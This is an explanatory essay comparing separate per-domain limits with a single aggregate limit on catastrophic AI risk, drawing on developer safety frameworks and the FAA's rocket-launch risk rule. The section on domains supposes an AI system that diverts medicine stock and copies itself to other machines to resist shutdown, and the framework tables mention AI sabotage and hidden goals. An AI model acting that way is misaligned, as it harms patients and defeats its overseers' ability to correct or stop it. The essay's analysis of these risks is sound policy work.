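# Separate limits for each hazard or one total limit on catastrophic AI risk

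## What a limit on catastrophic risk states, and three ways to set one

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, and a small number of companies build them. Such a system could help someone make a biological weapon, help criminals shut down a power grid, or escape human control. Nobody can build these systems with zero chance of disaster, so governments and companies have begun to discuss how large a chance is tolerable. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would count as intolerable, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). A regulator can limit the risk from each hazard, the total risk from all hazards, or both. The choice affects how much risk the public bears and how freely a developer may shift that risk from one hazard to another.

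### The parts of a limit

In safety engineering, *risk* means the probability of harm combined with its severity. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, gives this definition under *risk* (2013), and writers on AI safety have mostly kept it. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a pathogen. The chance that the pathogen kills a given number of people is a risk.

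One way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them, which gives expected harm. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths and a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of a million deaths both come to an expected 0.1 deaths a year. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, prefer this product where severity is measurable. Another way is to set a *severity line*, the amount of harm at which an event counts as catastrophic, and limit the probability of crossing it. A severity line is cruder, since an event that kills a million people counts the same as one that barely crosses the line, but it is much easier to write into a rule.

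Thresholds for what counts as an AI catastrophe vary widely. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured in a single incident, or over $1 billion in property damage (reproduced in the policy archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Anthropic's draft of a federal bill uses much the same figures, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the thresholds of two other developers. xAI's is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI's is thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

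A severity threshold limits risk only when it is paired with a probability, and a probability means little without a time period. A complete limit also specifies which hazards and whose activity it covers. The table breaks three statements into these parts. The aviation rule comes from the US Federal Aviation Administration, and the last column is an illustration that Campos and colleagues offer for AI.

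| Part | US aviation rule | SB 53's "catastrophic risk" | Campos and colleagues' illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity line | Failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of property damage, in one incident | Damage to critical infrastructure, of no particular size |
| Probability | 1 in a billion | None | 10% |
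| Period | One hour of flight | None | One year |
| Hazards in scope | Failure conditions in the aircraft | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and certain crimes by a model without human oversight; evasion of control | Attacks that a language model enables |
| Whose activity | An aircraft's operation | A frontier developer's | Open |

SB 53 requires developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks that are "foreseeable and material". The law has gaps because it sets no limit on how probable a catastrophe may be before a developer has to stop.

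The period a limit covers deserves more care than it usually gets. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts think an AI-related catastrophe has a 0.3% chance of happening by 2030 and a 2% chance of happening by 2050. The second figure is nearly seven times the first, but spread evenly over the years from 2026, both come to a little under 0.1% a year. Koessler and colleagues suggest twelve months as a natural period for AI because it fits the business cycle, but they point out that a biological weapon may take several years to develop, so the harm would fall outside a twelve-month window after a model's release. A limit on the chance that the event happens in any given year avoids this problem, because the attack counts in the year it kills people, whenever the preparations began.

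Koessler and colleagues observe that a limit covering fewer scenarios should be lower, because it covers a smaller part of the overall risk. A limit's scope also includes a rule about causes. As a minimum, Koessler and colleagues use the lawyers' "but for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the model. They suggest that a limit might also stop at direct effects, so that it would count a death in an attack that a model made possible but not a job lost to automation. A nuclear regulator can set a limit for the area around a power station, but a model's users and victims may be anywhere, so a limit on AI risk probably has to cover the whole world.

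The obvious choice is to apply the limit to each developer's activity separately, as SB 53 does. But ten developers who each stay within the limit may together expose the public to much more risk than the limit allows for any one of them.

A limit normally applies to *residual risk*, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Risk managers distinguish this from *inherent risk*, the risk before safeguards (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). A model with extensive knowledge of virology may have a high inherent risk but a low residual risk if its developer's filters stop nearly all dangerous requests.

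*Total risk* is the overall chance of a catastrophic event, whether or not AI contributes, and *marginal risk* is the increase that AI causes. Where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase. They would state that limit in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

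### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

AI developers mostly do not write their limits as probabilities. A *risk threshold*, like the aviation rule, limits the likelihood of harm of a given severity. A *capability threshold* limits what a model can do, and developers use it as a proxy for risk. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that can provide clear instructions for synthesizing a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. A developer whose model reaches such a threshold is supposed to add safeguards or hold the model back.

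The Frontier Model Forum reported in February 2025 that capability thresholds were the most common type, and Ziosi and colleagues described the same practice in April 2026. Developers use them because they can test what a model does, while estimates of the resulting risk rest on little data and a lot of judgment. Stelling and colleagues reviewed the safety frameworks of twelve developers and found that none expresses the developer's risk tolerance in terms of both severity and probability.

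What a capability threshold leaves out is easiest to see in the formula that Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They take one *pathway* at a time, meaning one chain of steps from an AI system to harm, and compute

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success.

A test of a model's skill bears most directly on the middle term. It is a poor guide to how many people would try, or how well hospitals and network operators would cope. Anterola and colleagues also multiply the result by a factor for how widely the developer makes the model available, since anyone can copy and alter a model that is free to download, and remove its safety features. Models with the same capability can therefore pose quite different levels of risk.

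Koessler and colleagues propose using a risk threshold to set a capability threshold. The developer or regulator first sets the risk threshold by deciding what harm to consider and how likely it can acceptably be. Analysts then build a risk model, which maps how an AI model's abilities could lead to that harm, and look for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the threshold without added safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, and day-to-day decisions rely mainly on it. Koessler and colleagues do not want the risk threshold alone to settle decisions while risk estimates remain so unreliable.

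Capability thresholds for different hazards cannot be added together, because skill in virology and skill in hacking have no common unit. The chance of an event that kills 1,000 people is measured in the same unit whatever the cause. Capability thresholds still allow some total amount of risk, but nobody can tell how much from the thresholds alone. Without risk estimates, a developer may accidentally be far more lenient about one kind of hazard than about another.

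### Four domains

A *domain* is a class of hazard that a developer or regulator treats as a unit. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarizes a discussion in which participants noted that developers often set capability thresholds for three domains: cybersecurity, autonomy, and a combined class of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Counting biological and chemical hazards separately and leaving out radiological and nuclear ones gives four domains.

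The typical biological worry is that a small group with little laboratory training asks a model for help at each point where such projects tend to fail, obtains a pathogen that spreads from person to person, and releases it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help.

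A chemical scenario is similar up to the release. An attacker uses a model to work out how to produce a toxic agent and releases it in a crowded underground station. The agent does not multiply or pass from one victim to the next, so the deaths occur near the attack.

In a cyber catastrophe, criminals might use AI agents to attack the control systems of an electricity network in midwinter. The power could stay off for weeks, and people would die in hospitals and unheated homes.

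Autonomy hazards, which many writers call loss of control, involve AI systems that act outside human control. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that there is no clear path to regaining control. It covers both people passively ceding control and systems actively undermining the measures meant to contain them. For example, operators might notice that an AI system managing a country's supply of medicines is diverting stock and try to switch it off, but find that it has copied itself to other machines. Patients could then die before anyone can restore deliveries.

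### Three arrangements

With several domains on the list, a regulator can set limits in three ways.

A *per-domain limit* applies to one domain and is checked separately from the others. A developer complies by staying within every limit, and nobody has to estimate the combined risk across domains. Current practice is closest to this approach. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks focus on whether each risk is acceptable, while criteria for accepting the overall risk are often absent or implicit.

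An *aggregate limit* is a single limit on the total risk from all domains. A developer may carry more risk in one domain and less in another, provided the total stays under the limit. Campos and colleagues start from this idea, defining risk tolerance as the aggregate level of risk that society will accept from AI systems, though they allow for different thresholds in different domains.

A *two-level limit* combines an aggregate limit with limits or shares for each domain. The EU's AI Act contains a version without numbers for what it calls high-risk AI systems. Koessler and colleagues note that both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk of these systems must be acceptable. High-risk AI systems are a separate legal category from the general-purpose models that frontier developers build.

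To compare the arrangements, suppose a regulator recognizes the biological, chemical, cyber and autonomy domains and sets the same cap for each. In each domain, the chance that a developer's models cause an event that kills at least 1,000 people must not exceed 1 in 10,000 a year. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any law or framework. The caps apply to residual risk, and the models "cause" an event if it would not have happened without them.

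These four caps are per-domain limits. An aggregate limit would replace them with a single limit on the yearly chance of such an event from any of the four domains. For a two-level limit, the regulator would either keep the caps and add this total limit, or start with the total and divide it among the domains. Both approaches require the regulator to set a total, which the four caps alone do not.

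The four caps leave unclear what total risk the regulator meant to allow. Perhaps the regulator thought the public should bear at most 1 in 10,000 a year from this developer altogether, and somebody copied that number into every domain. Perhaps the regulator split a larger total evenly. Or perhaps nobody thought about a total, and four groups of specialists each settled on the same round number. The wording of the caps would be identical in every case. A developer just under each cap complies with the rule, even if the regulator wanted 1 in 10,000 overall and the public now bears more than that. If the regulator had followed the developers' habit of putting biological and chemical weapons under one heading, with the same cap, there would be three caps instead of four, and the rule would permit less risk without anyone having decided to lower it.

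## The case for a separate limit in each domain

Most frontier developers already set their thresholds one domain at a time, and defenders of this practice point first to the differences between domains. A virologist, a network engineer and a researcher who studies deceptive AI systems look for different evidence and would fix different things. With separate limits, each can define one that suits the hazard and check it without waiting for the others. A developer that fails one check has to act even if its models do well on the rest. Nobody can yet produce an estimate of total risk that experts in all these fields would trust, so a regulator who insists on having one first may go years without any limit.

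The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes the usual procedure in two steps. Developers first ask whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm if they released it without extra safeguards. If it does, they ask whether the safeguards they have added make release or further training acceptable. The procedure doesn't require them to compare domains or add up their risks.

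### What the developers' frameworks contain

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on July 8, 2026 has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The other two concern misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, and AI systems that automate research. The last two columns of the table combine Anthropic's plans with its recommendations for the industry.

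| Threshold | What a model can do once it crosses | Whom or what the safeguards must stop | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain a weapon and use it | Individuals and small teams | Filters on requests and answers, access controls, protection against theft of the model |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Replace the world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Well-funded teams | Similar filters over a wider range of uses, tighter security |
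| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | The AI system itself | Monitoring, code review and restricted access inside the company, evidence that the model does not tend to deceive |
| Automated research and development | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or help to double the pace of AI progress | State-backed attackers, company insiders and AI systems | Logs of all critical development work, much stronger security, systematic tests of the model's behavior |

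Some of these thresholds contain numbers, but none of the numbers is a limit on risk. "Double the pace" means as much progress in one year as Anthropic would otherwise expect in two. A "competitive cost" is within a factor of five of what the human researchers cost. For novel weapons, Anthropic has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19, but it does not say what probability of such an event would be too high.

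Anthropic has also loosened the link between crossing a threshold and stopping work. Its original 2023 policy promised a pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from its stricter recommendations for the industry, and it promises to delay work only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. It argues that a careful developer that pauses alone may leave less careful ones in the lead. This worry is reasonable, but under the new policy the thresholds are no longer limits in the ordinary sense, because Anthropic can cross one, carry out its planned safeguards, and continue even if it falls short of its own recommendations for the industry.

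The policy does contain an overall test. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, in which it must assess the risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, give an overall assessment, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic has not set a method for combining the four assessments or a limit on the total risk, so the overall test depends on judgment.

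The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. But Anthropic's proposal for AI legislation would require developers to test for four categories of catastrophic risk, including offensive cyber operations.

OpenAI sets a threshold for cyberattacks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In a separate document published in May 2026 to show how it complies with California's law and the EU's code of practice, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

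Each of OpenAI's categories has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Safeguards are adequate when they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents this phrase as a stronger requirement than before, but it does not set a numerical limit. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, and that this makes the framework a weak commitment.

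In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Google and Meta, reported that every member's framework covered at least two of the three usual domains: weapons of mass destruction, cyber and autonomy. xAI's framework states a severity threshold, but Stelling and colleagues found in December 2025 that it gives no corresponding probability.

### Why the domains need different treatment

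In 2024, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung gave some practical reasons for distinguishing between deaths from biological attacks, chemical attacks and cyberattacks, though they do not insist on a limit for each domain. A regulator can then set numerical limits only where data or estimation methods are good. Capability thresholds are also easier to derive from limits that follow the same divisions. Koessler and colleagues add that different government departments may hold information about different hazards.

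The quality of the evidence varies a lot across domains. Chemical, biological and cyber attacks have historical precedents, while the Frontier Model Forum describes autonomous behavior as entirely novel, with no established methods for assessing it. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic addressed non-novel weapons by describing its models' capabilities and the safeguards in place. For misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, builds a case from eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Testers can give novices a model and see how far they get with a laboratory task. They have no comparable test for hidden goals, so Anthropic relies on indirect evidence, such as its experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training.

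Different kinds of harm may also call for different units. Campos and colleagues suggest that a developer might state its threshold for cyber risks in economic damage and the one for biological risks in casualties. An attack on payment systems could cost tens of billions of dollars and kill almost nobody, so a limit measured only in deaths would not cover it.

Safeguards differ between domains at least as much as evidence does. A filter that refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen doesn't stop a model from tampering with the training of its successor, and reviewing the code that a model writes inside the company doesn't stop a terrorist from misusing the model through a subscription. A per-domain limit can specify the safeguards that a developer needs for that hazard, while an aggregate limit can only require the developer to reduce the total risk, without specifying how.

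Separate limits also suit the way expertise is divided. Koessler and colleagues note that developers know most about what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold intelligence about malicious actors and society's weak points. A health agency and a cybersecurity agency could each run the checks that its staff understand. Anthropic already lets different external experts review different sections of a Risk Report, as long as at least one of them sees each section. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed only the section on automated research in the February report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers only that section of the August report. This second review was light and drew only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact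 it but made no redactions.

Koessler and colleagues would divide the work further by asking separate assessors about each stage of a biological attack, from the first idea through acquiring the agent to releasing it. This is one defense against the incentive a developer has to produce low estimates when it must meet a risk limit. An assessor who sees only one stage will find it harder to influence the final estimate.

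Separate limits also make it clearer what needs fixing after a breach. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on some of its traffic from May 2025 until April 2026, a gap that covered 133 million chats with contractors. Under a limit for biological weapons, a lapse like this counts against that limit, and the obvious remedy is to run the filters. Under a total limit, the developer could find the same fault but might argue that low risk in other domains leaves enough room to tolerate it for a while.

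A check in a single domain can also be quick. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing. It had run the evaluations over the previous few days and reached its conclusion the night before, without first having to settle anything about pathogens.

Perhaps the best argument for separate limits is that poor estimates in one domain do not prevent a regulator from judging the others. Suppose analysts put the yearly chance of a biological catastrophe between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 20,000, and the chance of an autonomy catastrophe between 1 in a million and 1 in 100. The sum lies between about 1 in 90,000 and 1 in 100, a range so wide that almost any limit on the total would fall inside it. With separate caps of 1 in 10,000, the regulator can at least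 see that the developer meets the biological cap.

Something similar has happened with limits that are not numerical. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, and METR concluded in its original review that the report did not adequately support this. The criticism did not change Anthropic's assessment of chemical weapons. Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for automated research in April and again in July, conceding that it had "proven difficult to operationalize", and it could do so without reopening the thresholds for weapons. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based that view on what it expects of future models. One day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, and it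 called that assessment uncertain.

Separate limits contain this kind of uncertainty but do not remove it. In the numerical example, the cap of 1 in 10,000 falls well inside the range for autonomy, so nobody can tell whether the developer complies. The regulator would need another test there, most likely a capability threshold. That is a reasonable approach, close to what Koessler and colleagues had in mind when they proposed more numerical limits for the domains with better data. But a capability threshold is only as reliable as the measurements behind it. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria, including that the danger is measurable, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

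### Deriving a domain's thresholds from a number

A per-domain limit can be more demanding than anything in the current frameworks. Campos and colleagues describe how a developer could start with a numerical limit and derive from it the tests and safeguards that engineers use every day.

The developer first sets a risk tolerance, the level of risk it commits not to exceed. Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to set it through a democratic process, but they want developers to publish their own until that happens. Where severity is hard to measure, the tolerance can be the probability of a described scenario, as in Campos and colleagues' 10% example for critical infrastructure.

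Analysts next build a risk model. They break each route to harm into small steps, such as a criminal group using a model to find a weakness in a company's software, and estimate how likely each step is. They can borrow event trees and fault trees from nuclear power and aviation. An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows the possible consequences, while a fault tree starts with the disaster and works backward to the failures that could cause it.

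The analysts use the risk model to derive pairs of thresholds. Each pair sets one threshold for a *key risk indicator*, a measurable sign of danger, and one for a *key control indicator*, a measurable sign of how well the safeguards work. The risk indicator is usually an AI model's score on a set of tasks. If the score reaches the first threshold, the safeguards must reach the second. If the developer cannot achieve that, it must halt development until it can.

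The tolerance, the risk indicator and the control indicator constrain one another, so that fixing any two determines the third. The simplest version of the relationship is

residual risk = risk without safeguards × (1 − share of that risk the safeguards remove).

Under the illustrative biological cap of 1 in 10,000 a year, if a model with a certain test score would create a risk of 1 in 1,000 without safeguards, the safeguards have to remove 90% of that risk. If a more capable model would create a risk of 1 in 200, they have to remove 98%. The developer can also start from the safeguards and calculate the capability threshold. If the best available safeguards remove 95% of the risk, the developer can accept a model whose risk without them is at most 1 in 500, and the test score that corresponds to 1 in 500 becomes the threshold. Campos and colleagues expect this second approach to be more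 common, because AI developers have few safeguards to choose from for the gravest risks and can more easily vary how capable their models are.

A filter that blocks 95% of dangerous requests may remove much less than 95% of the risk, because a determined attacker will rephrase a blocked request and try again.

The hardest part is connecting a test score to a probability. Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and revise them after seeing the group's answers. The experts might estimate which cybersecurity tasks a model would need to perform before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by 10 percentage points. Those tasks then become the benchmark, so a high score on it corresponds to an estimated increase in real-world risk.

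Expert estimation works best for cyberattacks, because criminals attack large companies all the time and experts can compare their estimates with what happens. Biological attacks are rare, so experts have much less evidence to use. For autonomy hazards, they would be estimating the chance of something that has never happened. A developer could therefore follow the same procedure in every domain and get figures of very different quality. That is a good reason to keep the figures separate and to give some less weight than others.

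### How the frameworks scored against this standard

Campos and colleagues work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that has since used their proposal to grade the industry. Stelling and colleagues turned the proposal into 65 weighted criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analyzing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. They scored each of the twelve frameworks on all 65 criteria, and for each of the 780 scores they recorded the supporting passages, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement.

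Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A developer that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most developers could improve a good deal by adopting practices already in use. The gap between the median and the best existing practice was smallest in risk analysis and evaluation, the group of criteria that includes risk tolerance. Combining the best practices in that group would have earned only 39%, compared with 75% for governance. Every developer scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Their thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition.

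These scores partly measure how far the developers are from a method that SaferAI designed and that none of them had promised to follow. The assessors also graded written commitments, which may be better or worse than what a company does, and they checked whether a commitment was present more than how good it was. The result on risk tolerance requires less trust in the scoring than the other results, because anyone can check whether a framework states a probability. Anthropic has rewritten its policy since the evaluation without adding one.

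Stelling and colleagues advise developers to state a maximum tolerable risk for each domain, but they do not ask for the figures to differ, so a developer could use the same cap in all four. They argue that a developer without a stated tolerance still accepts some level of risk through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders cannot see that level. They add that a published figure makes it obvious when a developer weakens its standard.

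The limits could weaken, because several developers judge their risk in comparison with their competitors'. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer that measures its risk against a fixed point in the past may fall behind rivals with looser safeguards. If it instead counts only the risk its model adds to what already exists, each release may look harmless while the overall danger grows, which the Forum calls "risk creep". Dividing the risk by domain does not prevent this, because it can happen in every domain at once.

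### Equal treatment on paper

The main weakness of separate limits is that they can be accidentally lenient, which Koessler and colleagues warn can happen when developers set capability thresholds without estimating risk. Suppose a developer demands strong safeguards at a "high" capability threshold in both biology and cyberattacks, so that it appears to treat the two hazards alike. If, with those safeguards in place, the yearly chance of 1,000 deaths is 1 in 1,000 from biology and 1 in a million from cyberattacks, the developer is tolerating a thousand times as much biological risk as cyber risk. It could probably protect more people by moving some of its security staff to biology.

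Ratings in words have the same problem. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". The rating for non-novel weapons also rose, but not above "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Readers have no way to tell whether one domain is much more dangerous than the other, because "low" could mean 1 in 1,000 in one chapter and 1 in 100,000 in another.

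Unequal limits are sometimes reasonable. Koessler and colleagues accept that greater benefits, or greater costs of reducing the risk, can justify a higher limit. A regulator might knowingly allow more risk from models that help to develop vaccines than from models that help to write malware. But when thresholds are set without estimates, nobody has made this choice, and nobody can defend or correct it.

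Defenders of separate limits can reply that the solution is to estimate the risk in each domain and use the result to set that domain's threshold. Koessler and colleagues recommend roughly this. They also point out that the estimates would let a developer direct its safety spending sensibly even without a formal risk threshold. I find the reply only partly convincing because it requires a risk estimate for autonomy hazards, and part of the appeal of separate limits was that biology and cybersecurity would not have to wait for that estimate.

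Rough figures would still help. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten can reveal a thousandfold difference between two domains, though not a fivefold one.

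## The case for one limit on the total, and the rocket launch rule that adopted it

People who favor a single limit on the total argue from the point of view of those who bear the risk. Someone who depends on the electricity grid and can also catch a new virus wants to know their overall chance of being killed, and would not be much reassured to learn that two agencies had each found their own part of that risk acceptable. On this view, a limit meant to protect people should apply to the combined risk from everything that threatens them.

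A limit on one part of the risk also means little unless one knows how many parts there are. Suppose a regulator caps cyber risk at 1 in 10,000 a year, then splits it into attacks on power grids, hospitals and water systems and gives each the old cap. The rule now permits roughly three times as much cyber risk, though the AI systems and attackers are the same. Under Koessler and colleagues' scope rule, a limit that covers fewer scenarios should be stricter, so the regulator should have lowered the caps when it made the split. How far to lower each one is harder to decide, since power grids may account for most of the danger. To decide, the regulator needs some total in mind, even if it never publishes one.

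Koessler and colleagues illustrate their rule with US rocket launches, where the regulator replaced three separate caps with a single cap on the total in 2016. The regulator published its reasons, the objections and the risk estimates for several launches, so readers can see the effects of such a change in unusual detail.

### How the launch rule came to have three caps

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial rocket launches. A failing rocket can hurt people on the ground in three main ways. Debris can hit them, its propellants can release toxic gas, and an explosion can send out a blast wave that breaks windows far away, which the FAA calls far field blast overpressure. The FAA measures each danger by the *expected number of casualties*, the average number of members of the public one launch would kill or seriously injure. A figure of 30 in a million means an average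 of three casualties in 100,000 launches.

The FAA took that figure from the US Air Force in 1999 and at first applied it only to debris, according to the history in its proposal for the change (Federal Register, 2014). In 2000 it proposed to make 30 in a million the limit for all three hazards combined. Commenters objected that this was too low. The FAA then considered a higher total and called an assessment of total risk "an ideal approach", but it had no historical data to justify a higher number. It also did not know how to add the hazards, because they injure people in different ways and analysts made different cautious assumptions about each. In 2006 it gave each hazard its own limit of 30 in a million.

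The FAA had said that a total above 30 in a million would be difficult to justify, so it was odd that it then adopted three caps that together allowed 90. The higher total still needed justification, but using separate caps let the FAA permit it without defending it.

### Why the FAA changed its mind

By 2014 the FAA had concluded that the three caps did not properly limit the number of people a launch might injure. It compared two hypothetical rockets. The first has a risk of 30 in a million from each hazard, or 90 in a million in total, and could launch. The second has a risk of 31 in a million from debris and none from toxic gas or blast, and could not launch, although its total risk is about a third of the first rocket's. The FAA argued that a limit on collective risk should depend on how many people a launch could seriously injure, regardless of which hazard causes the injuries.

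The FAA also had precedents for a combined limit by then. In 2010 the Air Force moved to a limit of 100 in a million for the three hazards combined, after more than 5,000 launches under the old figure. NASA made the same change that year, after about 129 launches. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) adopted the same limit for commercial launches, written as 1 in 10,000.

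The caps had also become a nuisance. By 2014 the FAA had waived its collective limits for every commercial mission to the International Space Station. *Waiver to Space Exploration Technologies Corporation of Acceptable Risk Limit for Launch* allowed the blast risk of a SpaceX launch to exceed 30 in a million as long as the total stayed within 1 in 10,000, so the FAA was already applying the Air Force's limit on total risk case by case. The FAA expected the new rule to make 38 waivers unnecessary over ten years and to save the industry and the government between $8.3 million and $16.7 million.

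The old objections to adding the hazards turned out to be manageable. All three calculations counted only injuries of at least level 3, "serious", on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, a six-level scale that emergency medical staff use. A casualty therefore meant the same thing whether glass, gas or falling metal caused it. Cautious assumptions were a slightly harder problem, because an analyst who wants to be safe assumes that everyone is indoors when estimating injuries from broken windows, but that some people are outdoors when estimating injuries from toxic gas. Adding the two results counts some people as both indoors and outdoors. The FAA encouraged applicants to use realistic assumptions instead, and pointed out in the Federal Register that the error would usually be small, because conditions that increase one hazard tend to reduce another. In a 2012 SpaceX launch, the risk from debris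 was 98 to 121 in a million, the risk from toxic gas was less than 10 in a million, and the risk from blast was almost zero.

Nine companies and individuals commented on the proposal, and none opposed combining the hazards, but they argued about the number. Blue Origin wanted a limit ten times higher, 1 in 1,000, because government launch sites had sometimes accepted that much risk for their own reentries. The FAA answered that there had been too few casualty-free flights with a risk above 1 in 10,000 to support the higher limit, and that an everyday limit should be stricter than what a regulator might accept in unusual circumstances.

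ACTA, a firm that analyzes launch risk, and an individual commenter used the argument about small numbers against the FAA, warning that a few successful launches could not justify raising the limit at all. The FAA replied that it was not relying on those launches. The law allows it to regulate only as far as safety requires, and two experienced agencies had found no reason for a total limit below 100 in a million.

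ACTA was right about the launch record. Even if all 5,000 Air Force launches had carried a risk of 90 in a million, the expected number of casualties would be less than 0.5. A record without casualties would be unsurprising even if the true risk had been twice the estimate. Rocket failures are much more informative because they are common. The Delta II, for example, had failed nine times in 227 launches by the time the FAA looked at it. Analysts can combine a failure rate like this with models of where the pieces would fall and who lives there. The case for 1 in 10,000 rests on those calculations and a judgment about what risk is tolerable, and only slightly on the absence of casualties.

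### When one hazard uses the whole allowance

The old rule capped each of three hazards at 30 in a million, and the new rule limits their total to 100. One hazard usually dominates a launch's risk, and for such launches the new limit is more than three times as lenient. A rocket that endangered people almost entirely through debris, for example, had to stay near 30 and may now go up to 100. Koessler and colleagues conclude that the overall threshold stayed about the same, which is true of the maximum total, since the old caps add up to 90. But a launch could reach 90 only if its risk was spread evenly over the three hazards.

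For example, on a Falcon 9 launch in December 2015, shortly before the change, SpaceX wanted to fly the first stage back to Cape Canaveral, which nobody had yet tried with an orbital rocket of this class. The Air Force estimated the risk at 118 in a million with the usual daytime population at the Cape, and 86 in a million if visitors, journalists and non-essential staff left. The FAA's *Waiver of Acceptable Risk Restriction for Launch* (2016) divides the 86 into 76 for the ascent and the flight back, 7 for passing over Europe, and less than 3 for dropping the upper stage into the Pacific. Nearly all of the risk came from debris.

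The launch's risk of 86 in a million was almost three times the debris cap but below the sum of the three caps. The FAA granted a waiver on condition that the total risk stayed within 100 in a million and the risks from toxic gas and blast each stayed within 30 in a million. For that one flight, the FAA used a two-level limit, with a cap on the total and two of the old caps beneath it.

Someone who cares only about total exposure has no reason to object to this launch, because a risk of 86 in a million from debris is no worse than the same risk spread over three hazards. Still, the old caps had held most launches well below 90 in a million, and the public lost that extra protection when the FAA removed them. The FAA accepted this openly because it had decided that the caps were stricter than safety required. An AI regulator could loosen its limits in the same way without noticing. If it replaced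 four caps of 1 in 10,000 with a total of 4 in 10,000, a developer whose risk came almost entirely from biology would be allowed four times as much biological risk.

### The argument about rounding

The most heated dispute was over the FAA's decision to round each launch's total risk to one significant figure before comparing it with the limit. In the FAA's example, a launch has a risk of 90 in a million from debris, 9 in a million from toxic gas and 50 in a million from blast. The total is 149 in a million, or 1.49 in 10,000, which rounds to 1 in 10,000 and passes. A launch with a total of 151 in a million rounds to 2 in 10,000 and fails. ACTA objected that rounding raised the effective limit to about 50% above Air Force and NASA practice, and that the difference between 100 and 149 in a million was "real and significant".

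The FAA replied that nobody can estimate launch risk that precisely. The largest source of uncertainty is usually the chance that the rocket fails. For one Delta II launch, valid methods gave average estimates from under 2% to over 4%. Two methods that the FAA considered equally good differed by about 40% for a stretch of the third Falcon 9 mission. For a new rocket with two successful flights and no failures, the standard method gives a failure probability of 28%, but there is about a one in five chance that the true value is at least twice as high.

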